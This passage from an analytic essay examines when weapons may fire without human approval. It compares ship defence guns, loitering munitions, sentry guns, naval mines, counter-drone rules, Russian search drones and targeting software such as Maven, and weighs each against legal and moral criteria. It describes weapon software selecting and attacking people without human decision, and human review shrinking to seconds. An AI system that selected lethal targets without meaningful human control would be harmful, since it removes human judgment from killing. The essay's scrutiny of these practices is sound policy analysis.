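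But interception alone is still not enough to mark the line. Velez-Green, arguing for automatic sentries, points out that a sniper may escape in the split second an operator needs to approve a shot. A gun that fired back at every muzzle flash would be responding to an attack in progress, but it would also kill people nobody had chosen as targets. Anyone who accepts the Phalanx but objects to this gun must think the type of target matters.

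### Objects and people

The legal case for treating objects differently is that some of them keep their military status however they are being used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would confine autonomous weapons to these "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become targets only through their use. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to its ordinary route before the weapon strikes.

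Azerbaijan did something close to the first half of that example in April 2016, when it used the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, to hit a bus full of Armenian volunteers. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), an operator was reportedly in the loop. A drone working alone would have had to identify the people on the bus and detect whether they had got off.

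People change status faster than buses do, because a soldier can surrender or collapse from wounds in a moment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law protects only those who clearly express surrender, and that machines can already recognise raised hands and a dropped weapon. It adds that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot who strafes a trench need not spot every wounded man in it. That describes the pilot's duty fairly, but the pilot makes a few passes and leaves. A machine that hunts soldiers for hours will keep meeting men it has already wounded, and its commander knows this before launching it.

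A more troubling objection from the same article is that a ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths. In its example, five to ten civilians work among the soldiers in an enemy command centre in a city. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone that shoots people in uniform or holding weapons would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, after mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, the duty to minimise harm makes the drone obligatory. That follows only if the bomb and the drone are the only options. Unlike an incoming missile, a command centre leaves time for an operator to watch the drone's camera feed and approve each shot, which would make those mistakes less likely.

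### The dignity argument

Many people would object to the drone even if it never mistook a mop for a rifle. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the usual reason in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* Decisions that affect people's lives belong to human beings, who can recognise the value of the life at stake, whereas a machine can only match a pattern. The target cannot appeal to a shared humanity, because no person is there to hear the appeal. On this view, the machine's owner wrongs the target even when the target is lawful and the machine works perfectly.

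The obvious reply is that a soldier selected and killed by a sentry gun is no worse off than one killed by a rifleman. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, more people live. People killed in ordinary war also rarely get to appeal to whoever kills them, since an artillery crew firing from 20 kilometres away never sees its victims.

This reply is right about the harm, but people can be wronged without being worse off. Suppose a court convicts a man by tossing a coin and he happens to be guilty. A fair trial would also have convicted him, but the court has still failed to give him something he was owed. The dignity argument can therefore still hold, provided its defenders can say what an enemy soldier is owed.

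One argument for requiring a human is that people should be able to appeal to whoever kills them. The law of war lets soldiers kill sleeping enemies without asking whether any of them deserves it. But it forbids killing those who surrender, and soldiers sometimes hold fire out of pity even when the law doesn't require it. The argument is therefore strongest at close range, where a human could have noticed something and relented. As an absolute rule, it would condemn most artillery, which few of its supporters want. They could reply that the artillery officer at least chose to attack those soldiers at that place, but that reply depends on how much the officer knew rather than on the possibility of mercy.

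If the argument succeeds, it gives a principled reason to treat a sentry gun differently from a Phalanx shooting at missiles. Its implications for targets with people inside are much less clear.

### Aircraft, warships and radars with crews

A pilot killed by a Phalanx in automatic mode has no more chance of mercy than someone in front of a sentry gun. The difference is that the Phalanx's software classified the object the pilot was in and never classified the pilot as a person to be killed.

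The criterion therefore has two versions. The first depends on whether the description the software searches for fits a person. The answer is usually clear, but this version treats two pilots in a jet differently from soldiers on the ground, though they die in much the same way. It also counts a mine sinking a frigate as an attack on an object, even though that can kill a hundred sailors. The second depends on who is likely to die. It follows the moral reason for the criterion more closely, but it would rule out automatic fire at jets and warships as well as at infantry.

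The Harpy tests both versions. An operator gives it an area to search, where it turns on a seeker that detects radar signals. It may follow programmed priorities, moving on to secondary targets if it can't find the main ones, and then it dives into the radar. A military radar is a military objective by nature, and its transmissions make it identifiable, so the Harpy does well on distinction if no similar civilian radar is nearby. But radars often have people close to them. The launcher vehicle of the Buk, a surface-to-air missile system, carries both a radar and its crew, so a Harpy that hit the radar would probably kill them. The crew can switch off the radar and hope the drone loses it, a defence that infantry in front of a sentry gun may lack.

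Governments have been wary of this weapon too. In 2014, CNAS found it curious that only the Harpy did this job, when the technology was decades old and many countries had built automatic defences for vehicles. According to SIPRI, Britain, Germany and the United States all began developing similar drones but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical trouble. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. By 2017, SIPRI found four operational models that could find and attack targets by themselves, all Israeli. Makers seem to have reserved the fully automatic mode for radars, while against armoured vehicles users preferred an operator who could abort the attack until a few seconds before impact.

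Users of the same drone keep a person in the loop for attacks on tanks but not on radars, which would be odd if nothing distinguished one autonomous attack from another. They could have practical reasons for this as well as moral ones, since tanks are harder to recognise than radars.

### What the sentry guns can do

South Korea's SGR-A1 is the standard example of a defensive robot that kills people, but the evidence about it conflicts. Samsung developed it in the 2000s for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that divides North and South Korea. It has cameras, a machine gun and software that reportedly recognises raised arms as surrender.

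In 2007, the head of the robot's design team told an engineering magazine that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers that the robot can make that decision itself, but the word "should" is weak evidence for this. A report from California Polytechnic State University, written for the US Office of Naval Research, is better evidence because it describes an autonomous firing function. Samsung denied having built one, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) described a gun that fires "if a human grants the command", and SIPRI reports that the robot can only alert an operator, who then takes over.

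It is not even certain that the SGR-A1 was deployed in the demilitarized zone. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted a plan to replace border guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test in which the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross. Velez-Green cites reports that the gun was tested in the zone in 2010 and that several units were working. SIPRI states that the army never fielded the gun there because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone, and that the gun has since been retired. The armistice is a weak explanation, since both Koreas kept armed guard posts in the zone for decades. None of these accounts describes the gun shooting anyone without approval.

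The record is clearer for the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM. Its designers meant it to do everything itself, including questioning and warning intruders through a loudspeaker. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers feared that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave it three modes, which correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. In the strictest mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand.

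DODAAM says that all its customers, who reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, use the strictest mode. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DODAAM and the South Korean military have tested the automatic mode extensively, and that customers can have most of the safety features changed. It was unclear whether the gun had ever hit a person in automatic mode.

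If DODAAM is right, buyers of these guns turned down the kind of automatic mode that navies have kept on the Phalanx for over 40 years. One reason may be that they don't need it. A person walking at 5 km/h takes almost ten minutes to cross the last 800 metres to an SGR-A1, roughly the reach of its machine gun, and a runner at 15 km/h takes about three. That gives an operator time to do a good deal, including talk to the intruder. Velez-Green's best case for automatic fire is a mass assault at several points at once, when a few operators could not keep up. The same argument about numbers supports the Phalanx, but on the border it applies to an invasion, not an ordinary night.

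### Place, time and the absence of civilians

A weapon that cannot move threatens only people who come within its range. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes older sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, and close to their operator. Being close helps, because a sailor operating a ship's gun knows roughly what is around the ship and can switch the gun off. But being fixed doesn't make a weapon any better at telling people apart, even though it makes the weapon useless for conquest. A sentry gun is more firmly fixed than a Phalanx, whose ship can sail into a crowded strait, and a landmine is more firmly fixed than either.

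There is a stronger reason to let a weapon fire on its own when it protects a crewed position, because it saves the people inside. A robot vehicle has nobody aboard to save, so protecting it doesn't justify the same risk of killing a passer-by. The makers of Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets, may have seen some difference. SIPRI reports that published details suggest Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if it loses contact with its remote operator. Whether a position is crewed still doesn't separate the weapons in dispute, because a crew could put a sentry gun on the roof of its own bunker.

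Limits on area and time matter because they let a commander foresee what the weapon will encounter. But they don't determine who will be in the area during that time. Nobody would accept an automatic gun that covered a market square full of civilians for one minute, even though its limits would be tighter than those of almost any Phalanx.

So perhaps the real requirement is that few civilians be present. The law already uses this idea. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to a 1980 protocol that prohibits dropping incendiary weapons from the air on a military target inside "a concentration of civilians". Other rules cover the same bombs elsewhere.

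Civilians live in the Demilitarized Zone, which is supposed to be the perfect case for letting place mark the line. The South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside it, and refugees and deserters sometimes cross it. Yet Velez-Green describes the zone as so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human there as an enemy. In 2017, a North Korean soldier ran across the demarcation line while his former comrades shot at him. A gun following Samsung's rule would also have shot at him, from the southern side.

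Even in a place with no civilians, enemies may be wounded or trying to surrender. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore still require human approval there for attacks on people and crewed targets.

### Naval mines

Naval mines have selected their own targets for longer than any gun has. The simplest, the contact mine, explodes when a hull touches it. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Naval mines attack objects, and moored ones stay in place, but a minefield has no operator who can call off an attack on a ferry. Mines from the two world wars still turn up in the Baltic.

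States have nevertheless kept naval mines lawful, within limits. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines bans drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. These rules limit when and where a mine can be dangerous, and they were written for a machine with no computer. Another article forbids mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, but any navy can get around it by naming a second purpose. The one-hour limit is easier to check because an inspector could time how long a mine stays dangerous.

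Naval mines are a problem both for those who would draw a line at human decisions and for those who reject any such line. Anyone who thinks that states have always insisted on human decisions has to explain why they tolerate a weapon that can kill sailors months after someone laid it. Those who reject any line have to explain why most states joined a 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines but not naval mines. States did this partly because landmines had killed and maimed very large numbers of civilians, but they still distinguished weapons set off by people from those set off by ships.

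### Speed, heading and other simple signs

The remaining way to draw the line is by how a weapon recognises its target. A weapon that responds to simple physical signs is predictable, but not necessarily discriminating. A landmine responds to a very simple sign, weight on its trigger, and is among the least discriminating weapons.

What matters is whether other things in the area share the sign. Suppose that L lawful targets and N other people or objects come within reach of a weapon. If it attacks a share s of the lawful ones and a share f of the others, the proportion of its attacks that hit lawful targets is

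P = Ls / (Ls + Nf)

A sentry gun that works by heat and motion, as SIPRI describes, reacts to everybody, so s and f are both close to 1 and P is the proportion of soldiers among those who come near. If 95 in every 100 are enemy soldiers, 5 in every 100 attacks will hit someone else, however good the cameras are. Suppose a ship's gun faces the same mixture, 95 missiles and 5 other objects, but only one in a hundred of the other objects is fast enough and on the right heading to trigger it. Then about one attack in 1,900 goes wrong. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the sentry gun depends entirely on its surroundings to keep innocent people away, while the ship's gun rules out some objects by their speed and heading.

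Better sensors could narrow the gap, and DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms. But no sign is good enough when there are no lawful targets. If nobody is firing missiles, L is zero, and every attack the ship's gun makes is a mistake.

### Combining the criteria

The table sets the criteria against the hard cases. "Accepted" means only that states use the weapon this way without much dispute.

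| Criterion | Ship's gun against a missile | Ship's gun against a crewed aircraft | Harpy against a radar | Sentry gun in automatic mode | Moored naval mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive purpose | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Depends on whose coast |
| Object as target | Yes | Yes, with people inside | Yes, often with a crew | No | Yes, with people inside |
| Fixed or crewed position | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
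| Bounded area and time | Yes, if on for minutes | Yes, if on for minutes | Set area, up to nine hours | Area only | Area only |
| Few civilians in reach | Usually, in open sea | Depends on air traffic | Depends on the site | Depends on the border | Depends on shipping |
| Signs that others lack | Mostly | No | Mostly | No | Not for a contact mine |
| Standing | Accepted | Accepted | Contested | Contested | Accepted, with limits |

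No single row matches the bottom one. The sentry gun meets the criteria of defensive purpose and fixed position, and the Harpy meets the object criterion. The Harpy also meets the criterion of good recognition, which the contact mine fails. The rows on area, time and civilians depend so heavily on where a commander puts the weapon that they can classify only a particular use of it.

Combining the defence and target tests works much better. A rule that lets a weapon fire by itself only in defence and only at objects would allow both uses of the ship's gun and a mine off its owner's coast, but not the Harpy or the sentry gun. American rules and bills on local defence combine similar conditions. This combination fits what states accept, but partly because states accept the weapons they already own. The reasons for caring about human decisions also don't explain why a pilot, whose aircraft is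 treated as an object, should count for less than an infantryman.

A stricter combination of conditions follows those reasons more closely. It would allow automatic fire only at an object with nobody aboard that is already on its way to hit something, in surroundings where little else looks like it, and for a period short enough that the surroundings won't change. The dignity argument does not apply to attacks on empty objects, and an imminent hit leaves no time to wait for approval. The last two conditions keep the risk to bystanders low. The ship's gun, like all the other weapons in the table, meets these conditions when it shoots at missiles but not when it shoots at jets.

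Premise 4 is therefore false of missile defence. A Phalanx destroying a missile differs in principle from a drone hunting soldiers, even if no sailor approved the shot. The argument still has some force against letting the gun fire automatically at crewed aircraft. A navy that allows this has to justify it by necessity, but a ship usually detects a jet early enough for a person to decide whether to fire.

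### Whether the line has to be sharp

Clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable targets can differ even if there is no sharp line between them, just as children differ from adults even though adulthood has no first moment. An opponent can still ask exactly where the line falls, since no single step between the two looks large enough to turn an acceptable target into an unacceptable one. For example, a missile has nobody aboard, and neither does a drone packed with explosives. A drone that only carries a camera isn't about to hit anything, but it may be guiding the missile that is.

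Laws deal with such cases in two ways. Some use a vague word and leave people to judge, as the law of war does with "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Others set a number, such as the one hour in the 1907 convention. That limit could as well have been 50 minutes, but the rule is still principled because it restricts how long a loose mine can endanger passing ships.

Vague terms do more harm in war than in most of life. When drivers disagree about what counts as careless, a court decides and its judgment is public. A navy judges its own conduct, often from secret records, and can call almost any weapon defensive. This is a good reason to prefer numerical limits where they exist, such as a maximum time in automatic mode or a minimum distance from civil air routes.

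A more precise rule is not always easier to apply, though. "Never fire automatically at a crewed aircraft" is about as precise as a rule can be, but the Phalanx cannot implement it because it cannot distinguish a jet from a missile. "Do not use automatic mode near civil air traffic" is vaguer, since people can argue about what counts as near, but a captain can apply it by checking a chart of the air routes before switching to automatic mode.

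## Automatic engagement beyond the defence of ships and bases

Ships' guns are usually allowed to fire by themselves because people are too slow to stop a missile. If lack of time justifies automatic fire there, it should justify it anywhere else that people cannot decide in time. On land, a group of drones arriving together may leave only seconds to deal with each one. When radio jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, the pilot cannot make the decision at all. An exception for defence could therefore grow to cover most of war, including attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation already see autonomy moving into ground operations and cities.

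This argument works only if lack of time is the sole reason for the exception. A navy can also point out that an incoming missile has nobody aboard, is about to hit the ship and looks like little else at sea, and that the gun is on for only a few minutes. An exception that requires all those conditions does not cover a drone that hunts for tanks, however badly the enemy jams its radio. It also matters who caused the lack of time. A ship's crew has no time because somebody has fired at it, while an army that sends a drone into jamming could have waited or used another weapon.

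Whether the exception stays narrow therefore depends on which of its conditions armed forces keep. They drop different conditions for counter-drone guns, strike drones and targeting software.

### Counter-drone weapons

Cheap drones have made the number of targets the main problem for air defence. In October 2025, according to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which are long-range attack drones of Iranian design, and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities. That is about 170 drones a day. But a Shahed flies at only about 50 metres per second, so one detected by radar 20 km away takes more than six minutes to arrive. That is over four times as long as a ship's crew has against a subsonic missile coming over the horizon.

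Small drones that hunt vehicles leave much less time. If a crew notices one at 500 metres and it flies at 25 metres per second, it arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, the crew has two seconds for each. Lack of time is therefore a good argument for automatic engagement when several small drones attack a vehicle, but a weak one when Shaheds attack a city, unless there are too many for the available defenders to handle.

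Ukraine's interceptor drones still mostly rely on human pilots. A pilot on the ground uses the Sting's camera to steer it into a Shahed, so a person picks each target. Gun turrets that aim themselves are closer to the Phalanx. The Bullfrog, from the American company Allen Control Systems, finds, tracks and aims at drones, and then a person authorises the shot. The company told Wired in 2024 that the gun could also fire by itself if the government wanted that, but this manufacturer's claim is not evidence that any army has used it that way.

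American guidance from the autumn of 2026 aims to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment, rather than permission to fire it. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September and the Pentagon released on 2 October. Officials must treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. The Pentagon's own summary, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), says that lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. According to the summary, the memo does not change the rules on operational use, so whoever had to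 approve a shot before the memo still has to.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate the review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now pass through the task force's legal adviser.

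The correction looks minor, because the legal review remains. The reporting rule may matter more to the human role. An official who delays a gun because of doubts about its automatic mode must now record the danger of the delay. Switching a gun from human approval to automatic fire ought to count as a new configuration that needs another safety review, but an official in a hurry could decide otherwise. Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" must not delay protection against drones. The memo was aimed at paperwork, but a requirement for human approval is a self-imposed restriction.

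Earlier guidance had loosened two of the conditions that keep the exception narrow. In December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, Hegseth removed limits that had tied counter-drone action to the boundary of a base, so commanders may now act across a wider area. The task force's director said that an unauthorised drone is a surveillance threat even before it crosses the perimeter. A drone that is only filming is not about to hit anything, so the guidance drops the condition of an imminent hit as well as the fixed boundary. It widens what the military may shoot at, but it gives the added power to commanders, so people still make the decision.

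The condition that few civilians be within reach is also becoming harder to meet. *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US command that defends North America plans to hold its next demonstration in a city. Tests in the series have included a shootdown at Yuma, in the Arizona desert, where stray rounds endanger fewer people than they would in a city. For aircraft, at least, there is a check similar to a captain's review of air routes before switching on a ship's gun. *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats* (Shepardson, 2026) cites an official of the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil air regulator, who said it had approved more than 1,000 "coordinations" on counter-drone deployments with the military and the Department of Homeland Security.

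A proposal in Congress goes further towards automatic fire. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a section drafted in May 2026, would give the Army 180 days to set standards for protecting ground vehicles against small drones. The weapons would have to be "networked and autonomous" and include "autonomous kinetic effects capable of neutralizing threats with minimal operator intervention". Kinetic effects use physical force, such as bullets or interceptors, rather than jamming.

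The text does not define "minimal" intervention. It could mean pressing a key for each drone, which would keep a person in the loop, or flipping one switch at the start of the day. The Army would have to settle this when it wrote the standards.

Trophy already defends vehicles automatically by destroying rockets. The larger change is the network, in which one vehicle's sensors would detect a drone and pass the target to another vehicle's gun. A gun could then fire at drones that were not heading for its own vehicle. It would also move with its brigade through villages as well as open country, so its crew could not know in the morning what would be within range by the evening. The proposal therefore drops the condition that the weapon defend a fixed place, and may also drop human selection of targets. It keeps the condition with the strongest moral justification, that the target has nobody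 aboard. The typical mistake would be to shoot down a friendly drone, but people would still be at risk from rounds that miss and from the system misidentifying a low-flying helicopter as a drone.

### Strike drones that lose contact

In an attack, human control is limited by loss of contact with the weapon rather than by lack of time. CSIS calls the radio link the one weakness that all today's drones share, since jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it. A drone that loses its link can finish the attack in several ways, which differ greatly in how much of the decision a person makes.

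| How the drone finishes | What a person chooses | What the drone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to stored coordinates | A point on the map | Nothing |
| Locks on | An object on the video screen | Nothing, unless the lock slips |
| Searches | An area and a type of target | The object it attacks |

To lock on, the pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the marked target. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second steers itself for 20 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. Like a homing missile, it is semi-autonomous and satisfies even the approval reading of the requirement.

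A searching drone compares its camera images with a category, such as "tank" or "fuel tank", that it learned from training images. Nobody has looked at the particular object before the drone attacks it. The two methods can use the same camera and computer, and the distinction between them is not always clear. If a truck drives behind some trees and a similar truck comes out, lock-on software may follow the second truck, in effect choosing a new target.

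Both sides in Ukraine use lock-on at scale. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in their attacks until 2026. Search is more recent, and there is less evidence for it.

The best-documented case is a drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniya drones, a cheap Russian model, that had struck the city. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers holding terrain images for navigation, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that hit the petrol station flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators also read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise.

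The missing antennas prove only that nobody could steer or stop the drones, and a cruise missile can also fly without contact to a place that somebody chose. The claim that the drones picked targets themselves rests on their code, as described by people on one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack. The account is plausible and better supported than most claims about autonomous weapons.

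Even if the account is right, a person made part of the choice. The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where its software picks out something like a propane tank to hit. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, also reports that operators had directed the drone. A rule that a person must select the target might not have saved the three people who died, since on this account someone had already chosen to attack the station.

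Less is known about the V2U, another Russian drone, which is often cited as proof that fully autonomous weapons are in service. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but is not consistent about what that means. It writes in one passage that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements might both be true if end-to-end autonomy includes planning a route and deciding how to strike, as CSIS seems to intend, because a weapon can select and engage a target without doing either. But neither passage describes an attack in which a V2U chose its own target. It is reasonably well established that Russia has built and used the drone, but not how often or how accurately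 it has selected targets without a person.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Reports by late August mentioned no deaths from attacks by these systems.

A strike drone that searches for its own target meets almost none of the conditions of the defensive exception. It is attacking, its target is not about to hit anything, people may be inside or beside the target, and other objects nearby may look much the same. A person selects the target only in the loose sense of choosing an area and a category. A weapon that locks on to a target also fails most of these conditions, but it needs no exception because a person still selects the target.

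Both sides also avoid that trade by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot keeps watching until impact. The cable often limits range to 10 or 20 km, and it can snag or break. For longer flights, an army can use lock-on or fixed coordinates, though a drone sent to fixed coordinates will miss a target that moves.

The number of soldiers needed to operate drones is a stronger pressure towards automatic engagement than jamming. CSIS reports that a single strike by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides to attack. At that rate, sending 100 drones at once would take 300 to 600 people. Lock-on barely reduces the number of people needed, because somebody still has to fly the drone and find the target, but search could reduce it a great deal. An army that adopts search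 to save labour has a very different reason from the one that led people to accept the Phalanx.

The poor performance of automatic targeting, however, gives soldiers a practical reason to keep a person watching the screen for targets it misses, at least until the software improves. Matviyuk, who works with semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged.

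### Software that recommends targets

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and the Pentagon uses, combines satellite images, drone video and other data, marks possible targets and passes them to officers, but does not fire anything itself. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, according to ABC 17 News. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes.

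American forces used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) adds that AI reportedly produced hundreds of recommendations and evaluated whether attacks would be legal. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

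That volume does not show how long anyone looked at each target. If "the first days" means four, the average is about 750 targets a day, or one every two minutes around the clock, but officers work in parallel, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 375 hours a day, which 32 analysts could do in twelve-hour shifts, and the United States can find that many. Hurried review in a planned air campaign is therefore the result of choices about staff and tempo, whereas a gun crew under missile attack has only a few seconds to act.

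The best-known figure for how long a person takes to approve a target comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using a system to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examine targets independently. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found AI-recommended targets were not corroborated enough, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. There is plenty of time to decide whether to strike a man asleep at home, so the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets.

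A ship's gun needs automatic mode because of the incoming missile's distance and speed, which do not change when the other side buys better software. Supporters of faster targeting would argue that time is always short in war, because the side that decides first gains an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out this case using the OODA loop, a military model of combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The argument has some merit, since a missile launcher may drive away while staff officers deliberate. But if lack of time means being slower than the enemy might be, there is never enough time, and an exception on that basis would have no limit.

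Human approval also failed in the war with Iran. On the war's first day, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that a US military investigation preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Newer satellite images showed that the school was walled off from a military base and had a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target. According to The Decoder, one of the underlying databases dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.

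The reviewers lacked independent information, much as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado. Software might have caught the error by comparing the images, but if it had only processed the same outdated data faster, the target would have come up for approval sooner.

On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. Automation bias is a good reason for this concern. The machine's accuracy also matters.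 In 2024 Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, though software of this kind has improved a great deal since.

Targeting software meets none of the conditions for the defensive exception. Its targets include buildings full of people, far from any ship or base under attack. It does not rely on that exception, because an officer approves each target, which satisfies a requirement for a human in the loop. The danger is that this approval will come to provide as little control over planned bombing as a stop button gives a gun crew facing six missiles.

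CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat some of this software as a weapon. It would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether inside a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The proposal addresses a gap that arises when one system selects a target and another attacks it. Suppose a program picks out a truck and sends its position to a drone that attacks only what it is told to. An official who examined the program and the drone separately might conclude that neither was an autonomous weapon, even though no person had chosen the target.

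The definition would not cover Maven as officers use it now, since a person still approves, but CSIS expects software to soon select and engage targets without a human. Its discussion extends beyond its definition to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Taken literally, that includes a program that sends ammunition to an artillery battery. CSIS wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy at once, and it argues that the rules should cover the software so that it is subject to testing and accountability.

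### Forty years of close-in guns

Defenders of the exception can argue from its long history. The Phalanx went to sea in 1980, and dozens of countries acquired weapons with a similar automatic mode. If such guns alone were enough to bring about general autonomy, it should have appeared by now. But in 2017 SIPRI found only four operational drones that could find and attack targets without human help, and the makers of South Korea's sentry guns say that every customer keeps a person in control of firing. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, notes in Task & Purpose that American forces have long used automation in weapons and targeting. He thinks that what matters most is whether AI only assists with the kill chain or runs it. A Phalanx in automatic mode runs its own kill chain, so that distinction also needs an exception for defence.

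The record is good evidence against a causal version of the argument, in which accepting one automatic weapon makes people accept the next. Russia's drones were developed independently of the Phalanx, and Maven grew out of software for analysing intelligence. The drones over Zaporizhzhia would probably have flown even if every navy had removed the automatic mode from its defensive weapons in 1990.

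It is weaker evidence about the future, because for most of those years armies gave up little by showing restraint. Cameras and computers could not reliably tell a tank from a bus, so a weapon that searched for its own targets would have wasted most of its munitions. Drones attacking without contact with an operator were largely limited to radars, which can be located by the signals they emit. By 2026 the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia's module is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. Jamming and the shortage of drone crews now give armies reasons to want such weapons that few armies had in 1990.

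The Pentagon has added an institutional reason by planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that CSIS hoped would become the core of such a command, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for the 2027 fiscal year was 240 times as much, at about $54 billion.

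Despite its name, the command's approved mission is about "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned drone can still have a pilot who selects every target. But a force that wants very large numbers of cheap drones cannot easily supply three to six people for each strike. Its planners will have to limit the number of drones, recruit far more operators or let software choose some of the targets. If a defensive exception applied whenever people lacked time to decide, planners could cite it to argue for using the software, since no small crew has time to examine hundreds of targets. An exception that covered only unoccupied objects about to hit something would still allow the counter-drone guns on the Army's vehicles to fire automatically at attacking drones, but it would not cover strike drones that search for their own targets.

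## How United States rules and bills treat defensive systems

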